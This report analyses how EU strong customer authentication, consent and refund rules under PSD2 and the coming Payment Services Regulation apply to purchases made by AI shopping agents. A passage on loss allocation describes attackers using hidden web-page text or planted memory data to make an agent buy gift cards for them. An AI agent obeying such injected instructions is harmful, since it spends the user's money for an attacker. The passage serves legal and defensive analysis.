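# Strong customer authentication and payments started by AI agents

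## How a payment is authenticated, and what an AI agent changes

Strong customer authentication (SCA) is a legal requirement in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Before a bank lets an electronic payment through, it must usually verify the payer with at least two independent pieces of evidence, such as a phone the payer owns and a fingerprint. India has an equivalent, the additional factor of authentication (AFA), which people often meet with a one-time password or a PIN. The United States has no general rule of this kind. All of these systems developed around a person who sees the price and the shop's name on a screen and approves the payment.

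An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a person, and some agents can now choose goods and start payments. The person may be asleep when the payment is made, which makes it harder to determine what they approved and when, and who should bear the loss if the agent buys the wrong thing.

### From the checkout to the bank

When someone (the payer) buys walking boots for €115 from an online shop (the merchant) and pays by card, three other firms are involved. The acquirer is the merchant's bank, which accepts card payments on its behalf. The issuer is the payer's bank, which issued the card. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the two banks and sets the rules for everyone who uses it. The acquirer and issuer are both payment service providers (PSPs), the legal term for banks and other regulated firms that hold payment accounts, issue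 cards or move money.

The payer enters her card number at the checkout. Before requesting the money, the shop can ask the issuer to check the payer's identity through 3-D Secure (3DS), a messaging standard that the big card networks share. The shop's software sends the issuer the amount, the shop's name and some data about the order and the device. If the risk looks low and the rules allow it, the issuer may accept the data alone. Otherwise it challenges the payer, typically with a prompt in her banking app that shows €115 and the shop's name, and she approves with a fingerprint or a PIN. The issuer then sends back a code as proof that the check took place.

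The shop then sends the payment request, with the code attached, through the acquirer and the network to the issuer. The issuer checks the code and the balance, runs its own fraud models, and approves or declines the payment within a second or two. The money moves later, from issuer to acquirer to shop, minus fees. If the payer disputes the payment, the issuer can try to recover the money from the shop's side through a chargeback. Under the networks' rules, the issuer usually bears the loss from a fraudulent payment if the shop used 3DS, which is one reason shops accept the extra step.

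The issuer sees the amount and the merchant but usually not the goods, which becomes important when an agent is involved. An ordinary payment request does not include details such as the size of a boot.

### Authentication, consent and the authorised payment

In the card business, "authorisation" means the issuer's approval of a payment. Payment lawyers use the word for something the payer does, and refunds depend on this legal meaning.

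The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), usually called PSD2, distinguishes authentication from consent. It defines authentication as a procedure that allows a payment service provider (PSP) to verify a user's identity or the valid use of a particular payment instrument, such as a card. Consent is the payer's agreement to the payment, and a payment is authorised "only if the payer has given consent to execute the payment transaction". The payer can give consent before the payment or, if the payer and PSP have agreed on it, afterwards. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that PSD2 leaves the form of consent to the contract between payer and PSP, and that one consent can cover a series of payments.

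A payment can pass authentication and still be unauthorised. A thief who has taken the payer's phone and watched her type her PIN may get through every check, even though she never agreed to the payment. Conversely, small payments go through every day without two-factor authentication, under an exemption, and are authorised because the payer wanted them. Refunds depend on whether the payer consented. Taylor Wessing notes that in many cases the PSP must reimburse a payment the payer did not authorise. A payer who approved €115 for boots and then dislikes the colour has to take it up with the shop.

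Authentication is evidence about consent. It tends to be good evidence when a person is at the screen, because the same tap authenticates the payer and expresses her consent. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025), which proposes a way to verify payments that agents start, describes a click on the Buy button as implicitly providing both authentication and intent. An agent can click the button too, but its click is no evidence that the payer is present, and only indirect evidence that she wants the boots.

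### Factors, passkeys, tokens and mandates

The two pieces of evidence in SCA must come from two of three categories: something the payer knows (a password or PIN), something she has (a phone or card) and something she is (a fingerprint or face). A password plus a PIN fails because both are things she knows. The two pieces must also be independent, so that a thief who gets one does not also get the other. A passkey, a cryptographic key stored on the payer's device, can cover two categories because she has the phone that holds the key and unlocks it with her fingerprint, face or PIN.

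Taylor Wessing sees these methods as the main difficulty for agents because each is closely tied to a person. Software has no fingerprint, but it can hold a password, and it can read a one-time code if the payer has given it access to her messages. The bank's system then records a successful check of the payer even though a program entered the credentials. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, from October 2026, reported that banks had detected personal AI agents active inside customers' accounts and were unhappy about it.

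A token is a substitute for the card number that works only within set limits, such as one device, one merchant or, in the card networks' newer schemes, one agent. A token stolen from a shop's database is therefore of little use anywhere else. This limits the damage from theft or misuse, but a token by itself is not proof of what the payer wanted.

Payment systems have also long handled payments made while the payer is absent. The payer starts a customer-initiated payment herself, whereas the merchant starts a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT) under a mandate. A mandate is the payer's advance permission for later payments, with terms such as payee, amount, frequency and expiry. For example, a gym member authenticates once, when she signs up, and the gym then charges her €40 a month without her involvement. The difference matters legally because the European Union requires SCA where the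 payer "initiates an electronic payment transaction".

An agent's purchase fits neither pattern well. The agent acts for the payer, as in a customer-initiated payment, but the payer is absent, as in a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT). Unlike the gym's mandate, the payer's instructions to the agent may not name the merchant.

### How much the payer hands over

How badly an agent strains these arrangements depends on how much the payer delegates to it, and there are roughly three degrees.

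When the least is delegated, the agent searches, compares and fills the basket, then stops. The person checks the shop and the total and confirms. This is a human-present purchase, and to the issuer it can look much like any other online payment.

The next degree is a purchase within limits, or a human-absent purchase. The user describes what she wants and sets conditions, and the agent later buys on its own when it finds a match. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records both arrangements. The user signs an "Intent Mandate" containing the general instruction, then a "Cart Mandate" for the specific purchase once the agent has found something. If she has approved the task in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase precisely meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate.

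Standing authority delegates the most to the agent. For example, a consumer tells an agent to keep her household stocked with coffee and detergent for up to €150 a month, and the agent chooses what to buy, where and when. She agrees to this before any specific purchase has been chosen. David Tilbury, a payments lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, describes a technical way to do this, in which the consumer completes SCA once, on her own device, when she joins a service, and that check authorises the agent's later actions.

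The human-absent degrees are more convenient. Tilbury observes that an agent that asks for confirmation of every small step recreates the old manual checkout. But shoppers seem more cautious than this argument suggests. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions on their behalf.

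Even so, agents already buy a fair amount. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later, on Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people had set it up. He said shopping was the most common use, with more than a quarter of users shopping through Muse and an average purchase of over $200. He did not say how many had completed a purchase, and some of these users may only have been looking. Muse purchases run through the payment processor Stripe. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that demand was high enough in the first week for Meta to have Stripe raise credit limits.

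Stripe's own figures suggest that AI agents account for a very small share of its payments. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, put the orders that agents placed through Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026 at $20 million. That is roughly 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe processed over the same days in 2025. At Muse's average basket, $20 million would be about 100,000 orders, which is tiny for Stripe but still a lot of purchases for which somebody may have to work out what the buyer agreed to. Stripe's head of economic research called agent-led shopping a three-month-old technology and said that the consumers who use it seem to come back.

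AI agents have also made live purchases in Europe, though there is less public data on them. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), a talk written for Nordic merchants, mentions Visa's July announcement of agent transactions with more than 30 issuers and merchants across the continent.

### The walking boots

Suppose the payer from the start of this section does not want to pay €115 today, or cannot find the boots at that price. She tells her agent, "Buy these walking boots in size 42 from any shop if they fall below €120 in the next 30 days."

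A human shop assistant could easily follow this instruction, but it is hard for a payment system to handle because the payee, price and date are all unknown when she gives it. On that day there is no payment to approve, only a description of payments she would accept. Suppose that on day 19, at three in the morning, a shop she has never heard of lists the boots at €112.

The agent could wake her. Her banking app would then show €112 and the shop's name, and SCA would work as its designers intended. But the purchase would again be a human-present one, and if she slept through the prompt, the offer might expire before she woke.

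Or the issuer could rely on a check she passed on day 1, when she gave the instruction. But Tilbury notes that the SCA rules require the payer to be aware of the amount and the payee, and neither existed on day 1. For remote payments, EU law also ties each authentication code to one amount and one payee (dynamic linking). He suggests some ways around this under the current rules. One is to turn the consumer's initial authentication into a token that the agent uses for later payments. Another is the exemption for "trusted beneficiaries", under which a customer whitelists particular merchants and need not authenticate again when she pays them. The exemption would work if she always bought her boots from the same two shops, but it doesn't cover an instruction to buy from "any shop".

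Consent is less of a problem than authentication when an agent initiates a payment. PSD2 allows a payer to consent in advance, and Taylor Wessing thinks a PSP could write its contract so that consent covers a series of payments that an agent initiates, as long as they meet the criteria in the customer's prompt. On that reading, the payer's consent would still apply if the agent took 19 days to find a matching pair of boots. Authenticating her in advance is much harder, because the usual methods require her phone and fingerprint at the moment of payment.

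Suppose the agent buys a size 41 by mistake. Taylor Wessing thinks a purchase that misses any of the customer's criteria would generally be unauthorised, and that the PSP which enabled her to use the agent would generally be liable for the loss. Tilbury says there is no guidance yet on liability where an agent is involved, and that it is unclear who is liable for one that over-orders, pays the wrong merchant or misreads an instruction. Taylor Wessing's reading follows from the PSD2 test if the criteria are part of the consent. But the firm acknowledges that the Directive does not mention AI, and it cites no court decision on the point. Until there is one, it seems safer for anyone budgeting for losses to treat liability as unclear, as Tilbury does.

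Other mistakes are harder to classify. If the boots cost €117 and delivery adds €9, her consent depends on whether "below €120" included delivery, which she never said. If the shop is a fraud that sells counterfeits for €60, the purchase may meet every condition she set, including "any shop", and she would struggle to argue that she had not consented to the payment. She may well have a separate claim about the goods, but the shop may have vanished.

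All these disputes depend on the wording of the instruction, which the issuer normally never sees. The issuer received only a request for €112 from a named merchant. Taylor Wessing also worries that if the PSP cannot work out why the agent chose as it did, it has little evidence with which to contest the customer's claim. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues for continuous checks on how an agent behaves, in addition to checks on identity and credentials. These might well catch an agent that suddenly orders thirty pairs, but would be unlikely to catch an order for one pair in the wrong size, because everything the issuer can observe about that purchase looks normal.

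Birch says a merchant must now find out three things about an order: which agent placed it, for whom, and whether that person actually told it to. A registry of agents can identify the agent, and a token linked to the payer's card helps identify the person. To show that the person gave the instruction, someone has to keep a record of it that the payer cannot later disown and the agent cannot alter unnoticed. Tilbury advises retailers and PSPs to log the agent's inputs, its outputs and the resulting payment instruction, with a timestamp on every step.

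## European Union: the two-factor rule in force under PSD2

Two legal texts govern how a payer in the European Union can buy the walking boots through an agent. PSD2, a 2015 directive, contains the rules on consent, authentication and refunds, which each member state has written into national law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) applies directly and specifies how an authentication code must work and when a PSP may skip the check. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, drafted the Regulation and publishes answers to questions about both texts.

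### What the rule requires

Article 97 of the European Union's PSD2 requires a PSP to apply SCA when a payer accesses her account online, initiates an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that may carry a risk of fraud or abuse. The last category is a catch-all that covers steps such as setting up a mandate for later payments. Because the duty falls on the PSP, a payer who completes a checkout without SCA has broken no rule, but her PSP will be in a weaker position if she later disputes the payment.

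For payments over the internet, PSD2 also requires dynamic linking, set out in Article 5 of the Delegated Regulation. The PSP must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to the amount and payee she agreed to, and any change to either makes it invalid. The PSP must accept each code only once, and only for that amount and payee. A criminal who intercepts a code for a €112 payment to a boot shop therefore can't use it to send €1,120 to himself.

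The Regulation relaxes this in two situations. If a card payer agrees to let her bank block a fixed sum because the final bill is unknown, as hotels often ask, the code can be specific to the blocked sum. One code can also cover a batch of payments if it is specific to the total and to the payees she specified. An agent that had found boots, socks and a rucksack at three shops could therefore ask her to approve all three payments with one fingerprint. Neither rule lets her approve a payment to "any shop", because she still has to know whom she is paying.

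The main obstacle is that on day 1 the payer doesn't know which shop will sell her the boots or at what price. The 30-day wait matters less, because Articles 4 and 5 set no maximum age for a payment code. (Article 4's five-minute limit applies to idle time after she has logged in to her account.) If she had known on day 1 that a particular shop would sell her the boots for €112, she could have authenticated the payment then under those two articles, although her bank's own systems might have expired the code before the purchase.

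### Why consent can cover a series and a code cannot

Article 64 sets much looser rules for consent. The payer can consent to a whole series of payments, in whatever form she and her PSP have agreed. She can give consent through the shop or a payment initiation service, and she can withdraw it. If she finds the boots on the high street on day 10 and withdraws her consent in the agreed way, a purchase on day 19 is unauthorised.

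Authentication is stricter because it protects the payer against impostors, who can appear at any time. If somebody hijacks the agent on day 18, a fingerprint scan from day 1 doesn't show who is giving it orders on day 19. SCA seems to work against ordinary impostors, since the EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank reported that it has helped reduce fraud.

The freedom to shape consent has a limit that agent operators could easily overlook. Ashurst's *AI Powered Payment Agents* points out that the form of consent is agreed between the customer and her own PSP, which for a card is the issuer. Telling a shop or an app that an agent can use her card might therefore not count as consent under PSD2 if the issuer never agreed to treat the agent's orders as hers.

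An issuer that wants to support agents can use Article 68, which lets it agree spending limits with the payer for a particular payment instrument. It could give her a virtual card for the agent with a limit of €120. The issuer still wouldn't know which boots or size she wanted, but it could enforce her price limit itself instead of relying on the agent to do so.

### Low value, trusted shops and fixed subscriptions

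When the unknown shop offers the boots for €112 on day 19, waking her to confirm the payment is the option that raises no legal difficulty, because it fully satisfies Article 5. If the shop then adds €9 for delivery, the authentication code for €112 becomes invalid. She then has to approve €121 and can see that the total exceeds her own limit.

The other routes don't require SCA at the moment of purchase. Most are exemptions in the Delegated Regulation. These exemptions are all optional for the PSP, which "shall be allowed not to apply" SCA but may still insist on it. An agent's operator therefore can't promise a customer that a purchase will go through when she isn't available to authenticate it.

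The low-value exemption covers remote payments of up to €30. The PSP must also track the payer's earlier payments since the last SCA, which must either total no more than €100 or number no more than five in a row. The boots cost almost four times the €30 limit, so they don't qualify. An agent that restocks a kitchen could use the exemption for small orders, but only for a few at a time. After four orders of €28 each, the earlier payments total €112, so a PSP that counts by amount must authenticate the payer again on the fifth.

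Either the payer's or the payee's payment service provider (PSP) can use this exemption. The EBA bases this on the wording of the Regulation, which refers to PSPs in general, not just the payer's. The shop's acquirer can therefore propose the exemption, but the issuer has the final say. Who used the exemption also affects which of them pays for a fraud.

The exemption for trusted beneficiaries doesn't apply because the shop on day 19 isn't on the list she keeps with her bank. The agent can't add it, since the bank must apply SCA whenever the payer creates or changes the list. Article 13 also sets no ceiling on the amount, so the bank may skip SCA for a €900 payment to a listed shop just as it may for a €112 one. Her €120 limit would protect her only if the agent obeyed it or the issuer had agreed to enforce it.

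The exemption for recurring transactions requires the same amount and the same payee every time. The payer authenticates when she sets up the series, and the PSP may skip authentication for later payments. A coffee subscription at €18 a month qualifies. The boots purchase does not, because it is a single payment and the price and shop are unknown. The standing instruction to spend up to €150 a month on household goods does not qualify either, because the amounts and shops vary.

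### Transaction risk analysis

The exemption for low-risk payments is the only one that does not depend on knowing the shop or keeping the price under €30. Article 18 lets a PSP skip SCA if its own record on fraud is good enough for a payment of that size and a real-time check finds nothing suspicious. The better the record, the higher the ceiling:

| Largest payment the PSP may exempt | Highest permitted fraud rate, remote card payments | Highest permitted fraud rate, remote credit transfers |
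|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The PSP calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of its unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments over 90 days by the value of all its remote payments of the same type. For example, an issuer whose customers made €2 billion of remote card payments in that time, of which €2 million were unauthorised or fraudulent, has a rate of 0.10%. That is low enough for the €100 ceiling, which requires 0.13%, but too high for the €250 ceiling, which requires 0.06%. The issuer therefore can't let the €112 boots purchase through without strong customer authentication. To qualify for the €250 ceiling with the same total payments, it would have to reduce its fraud to €1.2 million.

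The EBA answered in *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* that a PSP must calculate one fraud rate across all its remote card payments, whatever their size. An issuer therefore can't qualify to exempt payments between €100 and €250 just by showing that fraud is unusually low in that range. In the EBA's example, a PSP with a rate of 0.10% may exempt card payments only up to €100.

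Article 18, like the low-value exemption, refers to PSPs in general, so an acquirer with a fraud rate of 0.05% could also propose the exemption for the same €112 payment. The issuer could accept or refuse.

The PSP must then run a real-time check, which may be harder for an agent to pass than for a person. It must look for abnormal spending or behaviour, unusual information about the payer's device or software, signs of malware, known fraud scenarios, an abnormal location of the payer and a high-risk location of the payee. An agent that runs on a server in another country and orders from an unknown shop at 3 a.m. could trigger several of these checks at once. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) adds that many fraud systems flag rapid bursts of payment requests, which an agent can produce legitimately. The paper suggests giving these systems more context, such as the user's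 original instruction and a token that identifies the agent.

Agents' mistakes may also raise an issuer's fraud rate, which counts unauthorised payments as well as fraudulent ones. Taylor Wessing thinks a purchase that misses the customer's criteria would generally be unauthorised, and if so, it would count towards the rate. Suppose the issuer has reduced its losses to €1.15 million, or 0.0575%. Another €100,000 of mistaken purchases, roughly 900 pairs of the wrong boots, would raise the rate to 0.0625%. If it stayed above 0.06% for two quarters in a row, the issuer would have to stop exempting payments between €100 and €250, including those customers make themselves.

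### Merchant-initiated transactions

A merchant-initiated transaction (MIT) is outside the SCA requirement because the payee initiates it. PSD2 does not define MITs, but the pending Payment Services Regulation is meant to. For now, the main guidance is two answers that the EBA published on behalf of a department of the European Commission. These are unofficial opinions, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

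The first answer, in the EBA's *Applicability of SCA to ‘card payments initiated by the payee only’*, is that a card payment normally involves an action by the payer and so needs SCA. There is an exception when the payer has given the payee a mandate to charge her card, the mandate is based on an agreement between them for goods or services, and the payer doesn't have to take a specific action to trigger each payment. If she sets up the mandate remotely, that step needs SCA.

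An association of payment firms then asked about charges with irregular dates or varying amounts. One of its examples was a prepaid wallet that the provider tops up whenever the balance falls below an agreed threshold. The EBA answered in *Payee-initiated transactions with irregular period or variable amount* that payments under a standing agreement can be payee-initiated, but only if the merchant holds a mandate to start them and they don't depend on a specific action by the payer.

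The wallet top-up is like the boots purchase in that the payment starts when a number crosses a threshold. A shop could probably have the customer authenticate a mandate on day 1, then charge her card when the price of size 42 falls below €120. But that mandate would cover only that shop. The shop that turns up on day 19 has no mandate from her, so the MIT route doesn't work for the instruction she actually gave.

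Even a shop that holds a mandate might not be able to use it for an agent's order. The agent acts for the payer, so its order looks very much like a specific action by the payer that triggers the charge. The party that submitted the first question regarded a purchase with a saved card as payer-initiated because the cardholder clicks the Buy button each time, and it is hard to see why it should matter that software clicks it for her. *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence* (Grabowski and Costea, 2026) concludes that agent payments are not equivalent to MITs. Ashurst is more hopeful and lists MITs among the arrangements that could benefit some agent services. Both could be right if Ashurst means services where the merchant decides when to charge.

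An agent's operator might try to fit the pattern by buying the boots from the unknown shop and reselling them to the customer. The customer would then know the payee on day 1 and could give it a mandate. The Commission department's wording seems to allow this. But the operator would take on a seller's responsibilities, including returns, and a court might still find that the customer's instruction triggered the charge.

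### Passwords, PINs and tokens

If no exemption applies, the payer must authenticate. PSD2 makes it difficult for her to do this by giving the agent her PIN and access to her one-time codes, because it defines a knowledge factor as something "only the user knows" and a possession factor as something only the user possesses. A PIN that she has typed into a chat with an agent arguably no longer qualifies, so the bank's system would record two factors even though one or both might be legally invalid.

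The payer must take all reasonable steps to keep her security credentials safe and must use her card or app according to the bank's terms. The issuer must make sure nobody else can access the credentials. The Delegated Regulation also requires the issuer to associate the credentials, and the devices and software she uses to authenticate, only with her. Ashurst notes that bank contracts commonly forbid customers to share credentials with third parties. A customer who shares them anyway may also put her refund at risk, because a payer who breaches her duties intentionally or through gross negligence can have to bear the whole loss.

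Ashurst suggests designing the service so that the agent never receives the credentials, or receives only a token. Freshfields describes a token with a limited life and scope that attests to the user's earlier SCA. The agent could present this token at checkout without receiving the PIN, which is clearly more secure. But the token may not satisfy Article 5 for a human-absent purchase, since a token issued on day 1 isn't specific to €112 or to the shop. Freshfields notes that no current rule explicitly addresses authentication initiated by a non-human, and suggests that firms may need to ask their regulators.

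The token works well alongside an exemption. The issuer can use it to see that a known agent is acting for a known customer within a €120 limit, which should help the issuer judge whether the payment is low-risk.

### When the operator of an agent needs a licence

PSD2 regulates payment initiation services, which it defines as initiating a payment order at the user's request from an account held at another payment service provider. A typical provider lets a customer pay a shop directly from her bank account without a card. The definition is based on what the firm does, whatever technology it uses, so an agent that starts bank transfers for its user seems clearly to fall within it.

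A company that only supplies technology may be exempt from licensing under the exclusion for technical service providers, which covers firms that support a payment service without ever possessing the money. But the exclusion expressly leaves out payment initiation services. Taylor Wessing's view is roughly that an AI company that builds the infrastructure may fall outside the licensing rules if a PSP handles the payment, but that an unlicensed firm can hardly bring a complete payment agent to the EU market without working with a PSP.

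Grabowski and Costea distinguish three possible business models. In the first, the agent relies on a payment protocol alone. They argue that if the agent initiates transactions from a payment account, this may amount to a payment initiation service, which requires a licence and carries the SCA duty. They compare this to screen scraping, in which a program logs in to a bank's website as if it were the customer. In the second model, a licensed PSP takes part. In the third, contracts divide the work between the agent's provider and a separate firm that manages the payment credentials. They think this firm can often qualify as a technical service provider, although the arrangement as a whole may start to resemble a payment scheme and trigger the rules on outsourcing by banks.

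Card purchases are less clear. When an agent enters a card number or token at a shop's checkout, the shop and its acquirer send the payment request, much as they do when a browser fills in saved card details. Ashurst notes that early agent services mostly used cards, and it treats licensing as a question that arises when agents move to account-to-account payments through banks' interfaces.

Another exclusion seems to fit shopping agents. PSD2 does not apply to payments through a "commercial agent" authorised by agreement to negotiate or conclude a purchase on behalf of only the payer or only the payee. An operator that buys only for its users might argue that it qualifies, but this would be harder to argue if it also took commission from shops. Ashurst doubts that lawmakers had AI in mind as a commercial agent, and building a business on the exclusion without first asking a regulator would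 be risky.

A bank must deal with a licensed payment initiation provider without demanding a contract, must let it rely on the bank's own authentication procedures, and must not treat its payment orders worse than the customer's own without objective reasons. In return, the provider may not hold the payer's funds, store her sensitive payment data or modify the amount, the payee or any other feature of the transaction. An agent would therefore have to finish choosing what to buy, and from whom, before it started the payment. The licence doesn't remove the need for the payer to authenticate, since Article 97 applies SCA and dynamic linking to payments through these providers too.

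### Who bears the loss

If the agent bought the right boots for €112 under the risk exemption, she pays, because she consented in advance, even though nobody authenticated her. Suppose instead that the agent paid €139, well over her limit, and the issuer had skipped SCA, so the payment was unauthorised. Article 73 requires the issuer to refund her by the end of the next business day after it learns of the payment, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the national authority. She must notify the issuer without undue delay once she knows of the payment, and within 13 months at most. Because the issuer skipped SCA, she bears none of the loss under Article 74 unless she acted fraudulently, even if she set up the agent carelessly. The issuer can recover the loss from the shop or the acquirer if either failed to accept SCA.

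When SCA did take place, the outcome depends on what she approved. If her app showed €112 and the shop's name and she tapped to approve, she consented to that payment. Her bank made the payment she approved, so if the boots arrive in size 41, her complaint is against the shop if it sent the wrong pair, or against the agent's operator if the agent ordered the wrong pair.

Liability is harder to settle when an agent buys the wrong size under advance consent, perhaps with a token from day 1 that the issuer chose to accept. Taylor Wessing would generally make the PSP pay, while Ashurst, like Tilbury, considers the liability unclear. One argument against Taylor Wessing's reading is that PSD2 defines a payment transaction as a movement of funds "irrespective of any underlying obligations between the payer and the payee". On that view, she consented to move up to €120 to a shop, and the size of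 the boots is a matter between her and the shop.

Whether the payment is unauthorised probably depends on which condition the agent broke. Price, payee and date are features of the payment itself, so an agent that breaks a limit on any of them has very likely made an unauthorised payment. Size and colour are features of the goods, and would limit her consent to the payment only if her contract with her PSP made them conditions of that consent, as in the contract Taylor Wessing imagines. A PSP that wants to avoid paying for wrong sizes could draft the contract to cover only amount, payee and date.

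If she disputes the payment, Article 72 requires the PSP to prove that it was authenticated and accurately recorded. Under the same article, a record that the card or app was used is not necessarily enough to show that she authorised the payment. In *Agentic Payments* (2026), Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. Like Tilbury, the firm recommends detailed records, which should also show the mandate, its limits and any SCA.

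She may also have a claim to a refund for a payment she authorised. Under Article 76, a payer can get back a payment initiated by or through the payee, as card payments are, if her authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the charge exceeded what she could reasonably have expected. She has eight weeks to ask. This could help someone who told her agent to "get a decent pair" of boots and was charged €480, but not someone who agreed to anything below €120 and was charged €112. The right doesn't apply if the shop's PSP is outside the EU, which is quite possible when the agent has been told to buy from "any shop".

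Finally, a third party may deceive the agent. Freshfields lists several methods, including deceptive prompts that turn the agent's tools against the user and false data planted in its memory. Suppose a web page contains hidden text that causes the agent to buy €112 of gift cards for the attacker. She consented only to buying boots, so on Taylor Wessing's approach the payment is unauthorised and the PSP refunds it. On the narrower view, where only amount, payee and date count, the PSP could reply that she allowed a payment of €112 to "any shop". If the attacker instead sets up a fake boot shop that meets all her conditions, the payment looks authorised on either view, and she gets no refund under Article 73.

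If the attacker steals the agent's access and spends with it directly, the rules on stolen payment instruments fit better. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or nothing if she couldn't have detected the theft before the payment. She also bears nothing if the loss was caused by the bank or by a firm to which it had outsourced its activities, which could include the agent's operator. The bank could refuse a refund if it showed, with supporting evidence, that she was grossly negligent, and giving the agent her PIN would be some evidence of that.

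When a licensed payment initiation provider started the payment, the payer's bank still refunds the payer first, then recovers the money from the provider if the provider is liable. PSD2 has no equivalent rule for an unlicensed operator. Freshfields therefore advises financial institutions to consider sharing the risk with agent developers by contract.

### Does advance consent already cover agents?

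PSD2 can be read as already accommodating agents. Its rules on consent are flexible, and it requires technical standards that are neutral between technologies and business models. Its definition of a payment transaction includes payments initiated on the payer's behalf. The exemptions from strong customer authentication also show that lawmakers did not require a person to take part in every payment.

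*Consent, responsibility and algorithms*, by the Spanish law firm ECIJA, takes the opposing view that the framework assumes the person making the purchase is also the one making the decision. Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity* reports a similar warning from the International Monetary Fund that multifactor authentication relies on explicit human action. Article 5 supports this view because it requires the payer to be made aware of the amount and the payee, which a PSP can't do if the payer is asleep when the agent pays.

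Each reading is persuasive about a different article. Advance consent can cover an agent under Article 64, but it does not satisfy Article 97, so a purchase made without the human present needs an exemption or must be a genuine merchant-initiated transaction. For €112 boots from an unknown shop, the only option is the transaction risk analysis exemption, which is available only if the payment service provider using it has a card fraud rate of 0.06% or less.

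Ashurst expects SCA to apply when an agent initiates a payment on a payer's behalf, and that seems right. The opposing argument is that Article 97 applies when "the payer" initiates a payment, so purchases initiated by an agent fall outside it entirely. But Article 97 expressly covers payments started by licensed payment initiation providers at the payer's request, and it would be strange if an unlicensed agent got easier terms.

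Neither the EBA nor BaFin, the German supervisor, appears to have published a position yet on how SCA applies when an AI agent makes a payment. The EBA (2025) is monitoring AI agents in consumer-facing banking and found that 55% of the banks it surveyed already used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, such as detecting fraud or helping call-centre staff.

The French authorities have been a little more explicit. Denis Beau, First Deputy Governor of the Banque de France, told a payments conference in April that agentic payments were still developing and would obviously have to fit with the requirements for strong authentication, but he did not explain how (Beau, 2026, *L'Europe des paiements face à ses défis*). The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement (2026), which monitors payment security in France, has included commerce through AI agents in its 2026–2027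 work programme.

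## European Union: the Payment Services Regulation awaiting adoption

The European Union has nearly finished replacing PSD2. A new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will set the rules on consent, authentication and refunds, and will apply in every member state without national legislation. A companion directive, PSD3, will cover the licensing and supervision of payment firms. The PSR keeps the basic design of SCA. It also gives merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) a legal definition for the first time and requires the EBA to draft new detailed standards, including the exemptions from SCA. Whether an agent may buy the walking boots while the payer sleeps will depend mostly on that definition and those exemptions.

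### From political agreement to second reading

The European Commission proposed both laws in June 2023. Parliament adopted amended versions on 23 April 2024, as Taylor Wessing (2025) notes. The vote on the Regulation was 511 to 22 with 75 abstentions, according to Parltrack's *2023/0210(COD) Payment services in the internal market*. The member states, acting through the Council of the European Union, agreed their negotiating position in June 2025. Talks between Parliament and the Council began that July and ended with a political agreement in Strasbourg on 26 November 2025, according to the cover note to the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

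The Council of the European Union's compromise text of the proposal, dated 17 April 2026, runs to more than 400 pages. Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reported on 5 May that Parliament's economic affairs committee had approved the deal on the Regulation by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

The Council adopted its formal position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. Matt Berryman, a practitioner who writes about payment authentication, noticed in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) that Parliament's website still listed that step as awaited several days later, because Parliament records the position only once its full assembly is told it has arrived.

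The October vote was the Council's first reading, so Parliament votes next, at second reading. The EU treaties give it three months from the formal announcement of the Council's position, or four with an extension. The committee's chair said in May that she would recommend accepting that position unamended, and rejection seems unlikely given the large majorities in the votes so far. Parliament does not appear to have voted by early December 2026, so PSD2 still governs every purchase.

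Most of the Regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. If the EU's Official Journal published it on 1 March 2027, for example, the main dates would be:

| What happens | Interval in the April text | Date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| The Regulation enters into force, and the new route for recurring credit transfers opens | 20 days after publication | 21 March 2027 |
| The EBA's deadline for draft standards on SCA and its exemptions | 1 year after entry into force | 21 March 2028 |
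| Most rules apply, including the MIT definition | 21 months after entry into force | 21 December 2028 |

The EBA's deadline would leave a tight nine months for the Commission to adopt the standards and for banks to build their systems to meet them. PSD2 applied from January 2018, but its SCA standards applied only from September 2019.

### What the new text keeps

Article 85 of the April text (Article 91 in the October version) is the main article on SCA. It requires a PSP to apply SCA when the payer opens her account online, "places a payment order for an electronic payment transaction" or takes another remote action that carries a risk of fraud. For internet payments, the check must still link to a specific amount and payee. The purpose, according to Recital 112, is to keep the user aware of both "at all times". (Recitals explain a law's aims and guide its interpretation, but are not binding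 by themselves.) The main obstacle under PSD2 therefore remains, because the payer knows neither the shop nor the price on day 1.

Lawmakers loosened the rule on factors slightly. A PSP may use two elements from the inherence category, such as a fingerprint and a face, if it satisfies its national authority that the two are independent and the procedure is secure. This doesn't help software, because Recital 107b limits inherence to the body's physical and physiological characteristics and "behavioural processes created by the body", such as the way a person types. A bank could learn an agent's usual behaviour and use it to spot a hijacked agent, but it couldn't count that behaviour as a factor.

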